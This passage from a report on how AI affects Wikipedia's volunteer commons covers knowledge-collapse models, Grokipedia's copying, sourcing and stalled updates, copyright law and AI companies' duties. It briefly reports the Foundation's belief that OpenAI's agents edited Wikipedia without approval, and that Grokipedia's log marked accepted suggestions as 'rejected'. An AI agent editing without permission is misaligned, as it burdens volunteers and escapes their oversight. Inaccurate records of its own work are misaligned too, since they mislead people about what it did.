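- automating the translation and adaptation of common topics;
- guiding new volunteers through mentorship.

The first priority has the best evidence behind it. By December 2025 the Foundation had also built a system that recommends risky edits to individual patrollers, according to Wikimedia Research. It is less obvious that translation helps reviewers, and WikiVault's first ten months suggest that the Foundation should plan for reviewing translated articles before it makes them easier to produce. The mentorship priority could help with the problem described in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, which recommends tools that teach newcomers to choose sources and judge text step by step instead of giving them a finished article.

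In June 2025 the Foundation paused a trial of AI-generated article summaries within days of strong opposition from editors, as Song and colleagues mention. Each summary would have given editors another text to check against its article, and to recheck whenever the article changed. WikiVault also met with scepticism, but the tool came from within the community and editors could ignore it. Its makers could also have withdrawn it if the response had been bad.

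### Which uses add review capacity?

A tool adds review capacity if it saves volunteers more checking time than they spend on its mistakes and the extra text it produces. None of these studies timed volunteers' checking before and after they got a tool, so any answer is partly a judgement.

Ranking edits by their risk of vandalism very probably saves volunteers time, because it shortens a job that patrollers already do. Source verification could save more, since checking references is one of the slowest parts of a review, but only if false warnings are rare or the author deals with most of them. CLAIRE and the missing-citation tool should make Wikipedia more accurate for each hour of work, but they also give volunteers more things to fix. AI-generated drafts and summaries take up volunteers' time, most of all when the person posting them cannot judge the text.

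Translation tools can reduce volunteers' work or add to it, depending on how editors use the time they save. Suppose an editor has eight hours a week, which is enough to translate and check one article by hand. With a tool like WikiVault, a translation takes one hour and a proper review another. The editor could translate and review one article, then spend the other six hours reviewing six more from the backlog, or could translate eight articles and leave eight hours of reviewing to someone else. Korean Wikipedia's growing backlog suggests that too many of WikiVault's users left the reviewing to others.

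## What would AI systems and the public lose if the commons decayed?

If volunteers stopped maintaining Wikipedia, AI companies would keep their old copies but lose a free source of facts that people continually update and correct. The public would lose more, because anyone can read how Wikipedia's editors settled a dispute and ask them to reopen it, which nobody can do with a chatbot's answer. The argument that AI could cause this decay has four steps, and the evidence is strongest for the first.

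### The feedback argument

AI answers reduce visits to Wikipedia, so fewer people start or keep contributing. Errors then last longer and new events get less coverage. Later AI answers repeat the errors and have the same gaps. If the worse articles also drive readers away, the cycle repeats.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits | AI Overviews cut search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5% in 2024 | Measured |
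| Fewer visits reduce contributions | Contributors elsewhere cut back by 42.8% after mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia | Measured for the block, conjecture for AI |
| Weaker checking lowers quality | Bad edits lasted almost twice as long while ClueBot NG was down | Measured for one bot, conjecture for a slow loss of people |
| AI answers inherit the errors | iPhones named "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem after someone vandalised Wikidata | Seen in single cases, conjecture as a general decline |

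*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reviews the evidence for a broader version of this argument. It concludes that studies support individual links in the loop, but none has observed the whole loop across a society.

### How many contributors would remain?

A simple formula shows how much depends on the second step:

contributors = initial contributors × (readers / initial readers)^e

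The exponent e measures how strongly the number of contributors responds to a loss of readers. It is 0 if the number doesn't change and 1 if it falls by the same percentage as readership.

If readership falls by 8% a year for five years, 66% of the readers (0.92^5) will remain. The last column of the table assumes that every contributor is equally likely to spot a given error, so half as many contributors would take twice as long to find it.

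| e | Contributors left after five years | Extra time an error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.5 | 81% | 23% |
| 1 | 66% | 52% |

More AI-written text would multiply the damage. If errors arrived 50% faster and each lasted 23% longer, readers would see about 85% more of them at any moment (1.5 × 1.23 ≈ 1.85).

Nobody knows the value of e for Wikipedia today. The rough estimates from the Chinese block correspond to an e of 0.81 or 0.35, depending on how much of the audience the block removed. Those values would leave 71% or 86% of contributors, respectively, after the five years.

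The 8% is also an assumption, since the Wikimedia Foundation reported a fall of that size for only one year. The formula treats all contributors alike, but losing a fifth of those who write edit filters would do far more harm than losing a fifth of those who occasionally fix a spelling mistake.

### Could better AI reduce shared knowledge?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask a similar question about a whole society. Their answer comes from a mathematical model in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The basic model makes five main assumptions:

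- Knowing about the case is useless without general knowledge.
- The same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own program and learns something that could help others.
- People ignore the benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make.
- AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

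When AI gives good advice, people gain less from working things out themselves, so they make less effort. Each is better off at first, but together they add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. The next group inherits less of it, which makes their own effort less useful, so they cut back further.

The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / next X = s + 1 / (X + c)

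Here the stock X measures how precisely people know the general facts, c is what their effort adds, and s is how much the world changes. If s is 0.1 and c is 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5, because 0.1 + 1/10 = 1/5. If AI halves c to 2.5, the stock gradually falls to about 3.9, even if people cut back only once. In the full model, they keep cutting back as the stock shrinks, so it ends up even lower.

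Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward shrinks. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). This elasticity relates effort to its reward and is different from e in the formula for contributors.

The threshold is 4 because, when X is very small, keeping the stock from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, people's effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than X² and can no longer maintain the stock.

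| Elasticity of effort | AI accuracy | What happens to general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any given level | Settles above zero, but lower the better the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if the stock starts high enough, otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

More accurate AI therefore always reduces shared knowledge in the basic model, but total collapse requires both very responsive people and very accurate AI. A moderate improvement in AI can still leave people better off, because they make better decisions even with somewhat less shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that beyond a certain accuracy, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain from more accurate AI.

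The paper also relaxes the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the stock of general knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough. If AI produces some general knowledge by itself, the stock never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it.

The paper contains no measurements of its own, and its model fits Stack Overflow better than Wikipedia. Programmers posted on Stack Overflow because they had a problem, and a chatbot now solves it. Few people write a Wikipedia article about sea otters to solve a problem of their own. A chatbot can take away a Wikipedia editor's audience or make the work seem pointless, but the model doesn't include either effect.

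In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone as identical and assumes that generations never overlap. Wikipedia has a core of long-serving editors who correct newcomers and may keep working for very little reward. These editors could keep the stock from collapsing for years, but the problem the model describes would return if nobody replaced them.

### What would refute the theory?

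Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI can discourage people from adding to shared knowledge, but they dispute that collapse must follow. Popular summaries of the model had presented collapse as a mathematical certainty. Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on, and it probably varies. Doctors and lawyers, for example, have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well.

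The appraisal's strongest objection is that AI already produces general knowledge. Its main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. In the numerical example, AI that supplied the missing 2.5 units would keep the stock at 5. AI could also make it easier for people to share what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's one-off fix into public documentation.

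This objection carries less weight for an encyclopedia. A laboratory can test a predicted protein structure, and software can check a formal proof, but an AI system cannot calculate who won a town's election last night or why a minister resigned. Someone has to find out and publish it first.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that earlier alarms proved exaggerated, such as Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. They concede that AI may be different, because writing stored people's reasoning while AI can do some of the reasoning for them.

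They list four findings that would seriously undermine the theory:

- People share as much as before in fields where AI use is high, once researchers have allowed for sharing that has moved elsewhere.
- People spend the time AI saves on harder problems and share the results.
- AI adds to general knowledge at least as fast as it displaces human contributions.
- AI's answers do not get worse in heavily affected fields, even after long enough for the losses to matter.

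The quality of AI's answers is an especially useful test because the theory predicts that it will eventually fall, while the optimistic view does not. Programming seems to count against the theory so far, since AI models have become much better at writing code even though Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its activity. But AI companies can run code to see whether it works, and they can learn from their users' private chats. They have no such automatic test for most of what Wikipedia contains, so progress in programming is weak evidence that AI would do as well without Wikipedia's editors.

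A fair test for Wikipedia would have to separate new facts from old ones. A stronger model could give better answers about the French Revolution while its answers about last year's local elections got worse, and an average score might hide the decline.

### Model collapse

An older worry is that the models themselves would degrade. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, and that rare material disappears first. They called the process model collapse. The usual reply is that developers can avoid it by keeping human-written text in the training data alongside the synthetic text.

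Developers now use synthetic text deliberately. Acemoglu and colleagues cite later studies in which rewording real text made training more efficient, while datasets written entirely by models could make the results worse. The rewritten Wikipedia articles in *It's All Training* are an example of useful rewording.

If volunteering declined, companies would keep the human text they already hold, so the decline would not force this kind of collapse on them. But that text would lack facts about recent events and corrections to errors discovered since it was written.

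### Could publishers or stronger models replace volunteers?

AI companies could license more text from news organisations and reference publishers. Wikipedia's volunteers already rely heavily on the news. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that mainstream media outlets make up 40 of the 100 sites that English Wikipedia cites most. A chatbot that can read several newspapers' coverage of a major event may lose little if Wikipedia has no article on it.

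The loss would be greater for subjects that newspapers seldom cover, such as the beetle *Estola albosignata*, and for facts that change long after a story has run, because newspapers rarely update old articles. Publishers also depend on readers, and AI Overviews cut clicks to their sites by 40% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so this substitute for the commons could decline in the same way.

Companies could also pay people to do the volunteers' work. People made 51 million edits to English Wikipedia in 2025. If an edit takes five minutes and the work costs $20 an hour, a year's editing would cost about $85 million. The time and hourly rate are guesses, but a large AI company could afford several times that total. Finding the right people would be harder than paying them, because companies would have to search for editors who now come forward on their own.

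A stronger model might instead read court rulings, company reports and scientific papers for itself. It would make fewer mistakes than today's models, but it would still need access to the sources. In the Foundation's test of recently added citations, software could not evaluate almost half of them, often because a site blocked it or the text was behind a paywall. Licences from publishers could open some of those pages. Someone would still have to decide what to do when good sources disagree, as Wikipedia's editors now do in public.

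In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested what models can write without sources. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model then compared a sample of claims from the articles with Wikipedia.

| Result for subjects that Wikipedia covers | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia supported the claim | 68.4% |
| Wikipedia did not settle it | 30.5% |
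| Wikipedia contradicted it | 1.2% |

The model seldom contradicted Wikipedia, but readers could not easily check nearly a third of what it wrote. Many of those claims could be true, since Wikipedia leaves out much. About 43% of the model's subjects had no Wikipedia article. Where other vetted websites had usable evidence on those subjects, it supported 57.6% of the claims.

A current model would probably do better, especially if it could look things up. But this test needed Wikipedia as its answer key, and the tested model had almost certainly learned many of its facts from Wikipedia in training.

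### Where Grokipedia's articles come from

The best-known attempt to replace Wikipedia's volunteers is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

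Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia. Of the articles, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers scored how close passages from the two sites were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. Any two articles on the same subject will be somewhat similar, so a score of 0.77 does not prove copying.

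Identical sentences are better evidence. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, yet it began with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". This is a small example of the last step of the feedback argument, because an AI-written page repeated a mistake that no volunteer had yet corrected.

Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, but did this study independently. Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on subjects from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) sums up the earlier research as showing that Grokipedia mostly copies, rewrites or paraphrases Wikipedia.

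Grokipedia was therefore a poor test of whether AI can do without volunteers, because it started from their work. Its choice of subjects also followed Wikipedia's readership. It had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles received 69% of English Wikipedia's human pageviews.

### Sources and errors

The sources Grok selected itself were often worse than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia using a list, kept by Wikipedia's editors, that rates frequently discussed sources.

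| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among millions of citations, and Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources overall, which gave each article more chances to include a bad one.

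A list made by Wikipedia's editors naturally favours Wikipedia, but separate reliability scores that combine expert ratings also favoured it. Fairly reliable sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

The headline of Dolan (2026), *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, seems to contradict the finding that Grokipedia cites more sources. The headline refers to Yasseri and Mohammadi's study, which covers different articles. Grokipedia's articles are also much longer, so they could have more sources in total but fewer per page.

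Yasseri and Mohammadi also found that Grokipedia cited more right-leaning news outlets than Wikipedia on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*. The news sources cited on both sites still leaned left overall, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. The most-edited pages include many contentious subjects, so the result may not hold for Grokipedia as a whole.

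Citation counts do not show whether the text is right. Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's biography of him and found 32 errors in 5,600 words, only seven of which seemed to be pure inventions. Wikipedia's 700-word biography had no errors. A second article had merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name. These are two articles about one person, but few readers could have checked them so thoroughly.

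Adair also thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding details in obscure places and adding context that Wikipedia lacks. Some of Grokipedia's faults may come from the way xAI built it, and a better-run AI encyclopedia is possible. Saeed and Razniewski found that their model, writing from memory, was more accurate than Grokipedia on the subjects of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles.

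### Five months without an update

Grokipedia let readers suggest corrections, which Grok typically accepted or rejected within about three minutes. These reviews stopped on April 24, 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles and found 13,002 suggestions still waiting. They also compared saved copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on June 12, but its article did not mention this, even though several readers had asked for the update. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

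The records also show that Grokipedia depended on unpaid people. Automated systems made 57.8% of the edit requests and readers made the rest. Thirteen readers made 42.6% of the human requests, almost 40,000 in all. Like Wikipedia, the site relied heavily on a few committed contributors, but Grokipedia's contributors could only send suggestions to a queue and could not make the changes themselves.

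Wikipedia's volunteers can leave too, but thousands of them are unlikely to stop on the same day without telling anyone. Each article's public history would show editing slowing down, and anyone who noticed could step in. Grokipedia's history was less dependable. After Grok rewrote many articles in March, the log listed some previously accepted suggestions as "rejected", even where the article still included them.

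If an AI encyclopedia replaced Wikipedia, readers would lose accurate articles, the right to change a page themselves, and the public record of who changed it and why. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes a Grokipedia biography that falsely claimed DiResta's research team had censored 22 million tweets. Grok decided whether to remove the claim, whereas on Wikipedia other editors could have removed it themselves and argued about its source in public.

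AI systems can also spread these errors. A March 2026 analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. During the five-month freeze, a chatbot could repeat an error from someone's Grokipedia biography, and that person had no way to get the article corrected.

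## What do AI companies owe the volunteers?

AI companies may owe Wikipedia's volunteers nothing under copyright law for training on their articles, although the law is less favourable to chatbots that copy text from the site into their answers. Companies have a moral duty to credit the volunteers and to stop burdening them and the Wikimedia Foundation. The claim that companies owe money for the articles themselves is much weaker, because the volunteers gave the articles away.

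### What Wikipedia's licence requires

Editors keep the copyright in what they write, but with every edit they release their text under CC BY-SA, a standard licence from the nonprofit Creative Commons. Anyone may copy, change and sell the text on two conditions. The first, attribution ("BY"), requires them to credit the authors and say whether the text has changed. A link to the article is enough credit, because its public history lists everyone who edited it. The second, share-alike ("SA"), requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to let others reuse that version on the same terms.

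A publisher could therefore print the sea otter article in a guidebook and charge for it, as long as the guidebook credited Wikipedia. If the publisher adapted the article, other people could copy the adaptation. A reader who learns from the article that otters eat sea urchins can repeat this without crediting anyone, because copyright protects wording, not facts. Szkalej and Senftleben, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, say that many commons projects rely on share-alike to prevent misappropriation.

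The conditions apply only where someone needs the copyright holder's permission. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, an AI company can ignore both conditions. The European Union has separate exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

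Wikidata's volunteers have waived their rights altogether, so an assistant that looks up a mayor's name there has no licence conditions to meet. Wikimedia's analytics datasets have a similar waiver, according to Wikimedia's *License information*.

### Where could the conditions apply?

An AI company may copy Wikipedia's text at several points, and the legal arguments differ at each.

| What the company does | Why the conditions might apply | Why they might not |
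|---|---|---|
| Publishes a training dataset | It contains the articles themselves | Publishing it may be fair use |
| Trains a model | Training makes copies | The copying may be fair use |
| Distributes the model | It may have memorised passages | Its parameters are numbers, mostly with no recognisable text |
| Answers from the model's memory | The answer may closely follow an article | The answer may contain only facts, in new words |
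| Answers from a fetched page | The system copies that page's text to write the answer | The copying may be fair use, or the site may have agreed to it |

The case for applying the licence's conditions is simplest for datasets. In *Clarification regarding Wiki content*, a member of the Foundation's Wikimedia Enterprise team told a developer who wanted to build a fully public-domain collection that anyone reusing Wikipedia text from it would still have to meet the attribution and share-alike conditions. But some large collections do not rely on the licence. The Signpost reports that Common Crawl has offered its archive of web pages on the basis of fair use since about 2008.

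Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) says courts and policymakers have largely accepted that training an AI model involves making copies. They still disagree about the legal effect of those copies, and US courts decide fair use case by case. If a trained model counted as an adaptation of Wikipedia, a company that distributed it might have to let everyone reuse the model on the same terms, which would be a much greater burden than adding a credit.

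Enforcement is also difficult. The Foundation cannot simply sue on the editors' behalf, because it does not own their text. Joseph Reagle, who studies Wikipedia, asks in *Could Wikipedia sue Neri Oxman?* whether the Foundation has ever sued anyone for violating Wikipedia's copyright. An editor could sue over their own wording, but would first have to find it in an article that hundreds of people may have changed.

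### The Foundation's court brief

The Foundation set out its position in *In re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, to decide without a trial whether training is fair use. On October 29 the Foundation asked to file an amicus brief (an argument from someone outside the case) in support of neither side. Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

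Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, gives the fullest account of it. The Foundation argues that:

- copying a page from a website should not by itself count as a "use" under copyright law;
- training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use;
- fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers was likely not.

On this view, a chatbot that copies a Wikipedia page into its answer must credit the page and share the copied material on the same terms. The Foundation says that ChatGPT and similar services reproduce Creative Commons-licensed text without necessarily meeting these conditions, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026).

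There are good reasons to treat retrieval differently from training, in which each page slightly adjusts a model that learns from a vast number of others. A retrieval system takes passages from a few known pages, so it can easily credit them, and its answer can replace a visit to those pages.

The Foundation also has interests on both sides. Volunteers use language models to find vandalism, so a ban on training could deprive them of useful tools. But they also need published sources they can read. In its announcement, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the Foundation warns that "blanket fair use could lead to a more closed web" with fewer such sources.

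OpenAI argues that retrieval is fair use too. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI says that Browse, the part of ChatGPT that searches the web, sends a query to Microsoft's Bing, reads the links and short extracts that come back, and requests whole pages only if they look relevant. It then writes an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers object to in Browse involved only Bing's extracts.

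The company also argues that publishers gave permission by doing nothing. From March 2023 they could have blocked Browse with two lines in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, but The New York Times waited about a year to do so. This argument applies poorly to Wikipedia, which already publishes the terms on which anyone may copy its text. It would be odd to read an unblocked page as permission to ignore those terms.

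OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. We can infer little from this about how often ChatGPT copies Wikipedia, because the count did not include Wikipedia articles, which developers often repeat in training.

Other briefs disagree about whether companies could pay for what they use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that markets for training licences already exist. Neither argument fits Wikipedia well, because its articles already have a free licence and the difficulty is crediting millions of them in a single model.

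The effect on the market is also hard to assess for text that costs nothing. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) argues that courts should count what society loses when AI weakens its sources of information, and uses Wikipedia as its example. If courts accept this argument, lost readers and volunteers could count against fair use even though Wikipedia loses no sales.

Stein had not ruled by mid-November. A ruling for OpenAI would not settle what AI companies morally owe the volunteers, because people can have obligations that no court would enforce.

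### Does using Wikipedia create a debt?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow rules can owe it to them to follow the rules too. John Rawls developed this idea in 1964 as the "duty of fair play". Suppose the residents of a private road take turns clearing snow, but one who drives on it every morning never helps. The road is no worse for this, but the driver is taking advantage of the others.

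AI companies look rather like the driver, because volunteers spend their evenings reverting vandalism and reading sources, and the companies use the results in products they sell.

Robert Nozick rejected the argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. After you have enjoyed listening from your window for months, they tell you it is your day to run it. Nozick thinks you may refuse, because people cannot put you in debt by giving you something you never asked for.

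This does little to help the companies, because a crawler has to request every page it takes, while someone near a loudspeaker can't easily avoid hearing it. In 1979, A. John Simmons distinguished between merely receiving a benefit and accepting it. He imagined a man who refuses to help pay for a neighbourhood well and then draws water from it at night. A company that downloads Wikipedia and gives it extra weight in training has clearly accepted the benefit.

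The more serious objection is that Wikipedia invites everyone to use its content. The commentary *Wikimedia Terms of Use* (2023) notes that reuse "is welcome" under the Foundation's terms. The licence also permits commercial use. Volunteers cannot fairly give their work to everyone and later charge the users who made the most money from it.

Readers also take the benefit deliberately, and most have never edited an article. If taking it deliberately were enough to create a debt, every student who looked something up would owe Wikipedia some work. Rawls had in mind schemes that need nearly everyone to cooperate, but Wikipedia has always relied on the work of a small minority.

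The argument from fair play does support a more modest claim. On this argument, people who accept the benefits of a scheme should do their part under its rules, and Wikipedia's rules require reusers to credit authors and share adaptations. A company that accepts the benefits therefore has a moral reason to do both, even if fair use releases it from the legal duty. Crediting each article that influenced a model is impractical. A company could easily publish which copy of Wikipedia it trained on and how heavily it used that copy, but the leading companies do not.

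### Did the volunteers expect something in return?

When Wikipedia's volunteers chose an open licence, sites that reused their work also tended to send them readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli describe an "original symbiosis" between Wikipedia and search engines that became one-sided and then began to break down.

The publishers' brief in the OpenAI case includes figures for the web in general from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In 2015, Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025, Google was copying 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI was copying 1,500.

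Wikipedia's volunteers never required anyone reusing their work to send readers back to the site. The licence would have let someone sell Wikipedia on a disc, which would have sent back hardly any readers. Volunteers may still reasonably feel that the exchange they agreed to no longer exists. That is a good reason to ask companies for help, or to seek different terms for future services, but it does not oblige companies to repay them for work they gave freely.

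### Duties not to cause harm

A company can wrong the volunteers without owing them anything for their articles. For example, a company whose crawler overloads Wikipedia's servers wrongs them even if it discards the pages it downloads.

The Wikimedia Foundation asks AI developers to credit Wikipedia and to get its data through the Foundation's paid service, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Jimmy Wales has also asked AI companies to pay their "fair share" of the costs they impose. A "fair share" could mean two different amounts. Suppose an encyclopedia costs $100 to run, one company's crawlers account for $2 of that, and the company gets a tenth of the total benefit. The company owes $2 if it must cover only the costs it causes, but $10 if it must pay a share of the running cost proportional to its benefit.

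The $2 is much easier to defend. Volunteers gave away their text, but neither they nor the Foundation's donors offered companies unlimited use of the servers. A company could object that a public website invites visits and that the Foundation for years offered no bulk copies of its images, but neither point justifies crawling text that is available in bulk or disguising crawlers as human readers.

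A weaker complaint is that AI companies wrong volunteers by drawing away readers who might have become editors. Wikipedia took readers from printed encyclopedias, and few people think it owed their publishers compensation. AI companies differ because their answers often use the articles they replace, but Wikipedia's licence allows competitors to do that. The loss of editors is also still a prediction. It gives companies a reason to link prominently to Wikipedia and share what they know about clicks, but until someone measures it, it is too uncertain to support a claim for damages.

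When AI-written text reaches Wikipedia without proper review, whoever posted it is mostly responsible, because a chatbot's developer usually can't know where a paragraph will end up. The developer is more responsible if its own agent makes the edits, as the Foundation believes OpenAI's agents did. Developers can help by keeping the hidden information that triggers English Wikipedia's paste warning, since removing it would make volunteers' work harder for little benefit to users.

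### Is self-interest enough?

Companies that need reliable new text have a selfish reason to support the people who produce it. But each one benefits from Wikipedia whether or not it contributes. Suppose five companies use Wikipedia equally, and every dollar spent on it is worth $3 to them in total, or 60 cents each. A company that spends a dollar alone loses 40 cents. If all five spend a dollar, each gains $2, but a company that spends nothing while the other four pay gains $2.40.

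Self-interest also gives companies no reason to treat volunteers well once their work is no longer needed. If a future model could find and check its own sources, a company that had supported Wikipedia only to protect its supply of information would lose its reason to continue. It would still have a duty to credit any text it copied and to keep its crawlers from overloading the servers.

### The public benefits of AI

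The companies reply that they make knowledge more widely available. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls AI "a force for good" and points out that the company lets publishers control how its crawlers use their content. In a statement in the same case, the United States (2026) also supports treating training as fair use and stresses its interest in a strong AI industry. The digital rights group EFF, which has often opposed broad copyright claims, warns that letting rights holders restrict training would endanger everyone's freedom to learn from existing works.

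Volunteers write Wikipedia so that people can learn from it. Chatbots can help people do that even when they don't visit the site, which is a substantial point in the companies' favour. Someone who reads only Korean can ask a chatbot about an article that exists only in English, and a child can ask for a simpler explanation.

But it is mainly an argument for letting companies use the text. Companies can provide the same benefit while crediting their sources and limiting their crawlers. People also need to be able to check what a chatbot tells them, and a link to the article helps them do that.

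### What do the volunteers want?

There seems to be no representative survey of Wikipedia's editors on how AI companies should use their work. Every contributor accepted a licence that lets companies profit from the text, which is some evidence of their views. But an editor who accepted it in 2008 is very unlikely to have been thinking of chatbots.

Individual statements on this differ. Wikipedia's page on large language models and copyright is relaxed about models learning from copyrighted work, and compares them to musicians, who have all heard copyrighted songs. *Construire un modèle de protection des contributions face à l’enclosure des contenus*, a proposal for a talk at Wikimania, the annual conference of Wikimedia volunteers, argues that AI systems do not respect the principles of Creative Commons licences. It calls for contributors to be credited as a group and to be able to oppose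 commercial use.

Neither statement shows what most editors think, and neither does the Foundation's brief, because the Foundation's lawyers wrote it and editors did not vote on it. English Wikipedia's vote to restrict AI-written text was about what people may add to the encyclopedia, so someone could support that rule and still be happy for AI companies to train on the articles.

A useful survey would ask separately about training, uncredited answers and payments to the Foundation. It should also include smaller language editions and former editors, since a survey of current editors would miss anyone who left in protest.

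### Who is owed what?

The Foundation pays for the servers, so companies owe it the costs their crawlers impose. Companies can settle those costs in a contract with the Foundation, but they still have a duty to credit the editors, which the Foundation cannot waive because it does not own the editors' text.

Companies owe editors credit whenever they copy or closely adapt an article, and should at least disclose their use of Wikipedia in training. Companies should also avoid wasting editors' time by keeping their own AI agents from making unapproved edits. These duties do not require paying each editor. Dividing money among millions of past contributors would be very hard, and nobody knows how many would want it.

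Readers also have a stake, because they rely on Wikipedia whether they open it or ask a chatbot. If AI companies' products are weakening it, the companies owe it to the public as well as to the editors to help repair the damage. Any wider duty to keep a public encyclopedia going falls on everyone who benefits and can afford to help, including search engines and governments. AI companies bear more of that duty than most because they use Wikipedia heavily and can easily afford to contribute, but those facts do not determine how much they should pay.

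## Which arrangements could keep volunteer checking healthy?

Volunteer checking would probably benefit most from money spent on training new editors, following up on their mistakes and giving volunteers access to sources they cannot currently read. Most arrangements that AI companies and regulators discuss instead raise money for the Wikimedia Foundation, which is not short of it, or try to bring back readers, very few of whom ever edit. An arrangement can help by supplying money, new contributors or review capacity, and the table gives a rough assessment of each.

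| Arrangement | Money | New contributors | Review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Enterprise | About 4% of the Foundation's revenue | None directly | Only if the Foundation spends the money on it |
| Limits on crawlers | Some, by pushing companies to pay | None | Protects the servers, but broke some volunteers' tools |
| Reddit's and Stack Overflow's licences | A lot, but for the companies | None | None directly |
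| Links in AI answers | Perhaps a few donors | Few at current click rates | None directly |
| Opt-outs from AI Overviews | None | Perhaps a few | None |
| Sharing revenue among sources | Possibly some | None | None directly |
| Levies and public funding | Possibly a lot | Depends on the spending | Depends on the spending |
| Gifts of tools and access to sources | Little | Few | Some |
| Training and follow-up for newcomers | Costs money | Yes | Yes |

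### What does Wikimedia Enterprise sell?

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for large commercial users, charges for delivery rather than for Wikipedia's text, which anyone may copy for free. Customers, including AI companies, get an API (an interface through which programs request data) that can handle very heavy use, and a contract that guarantees the service. The articles arrive with their tables and references already separated from the text. Each article can also come with two scores that estimate how well volunteers have sourced it, one for how badly it needs more sources and one for how unreliable its existing sources are.

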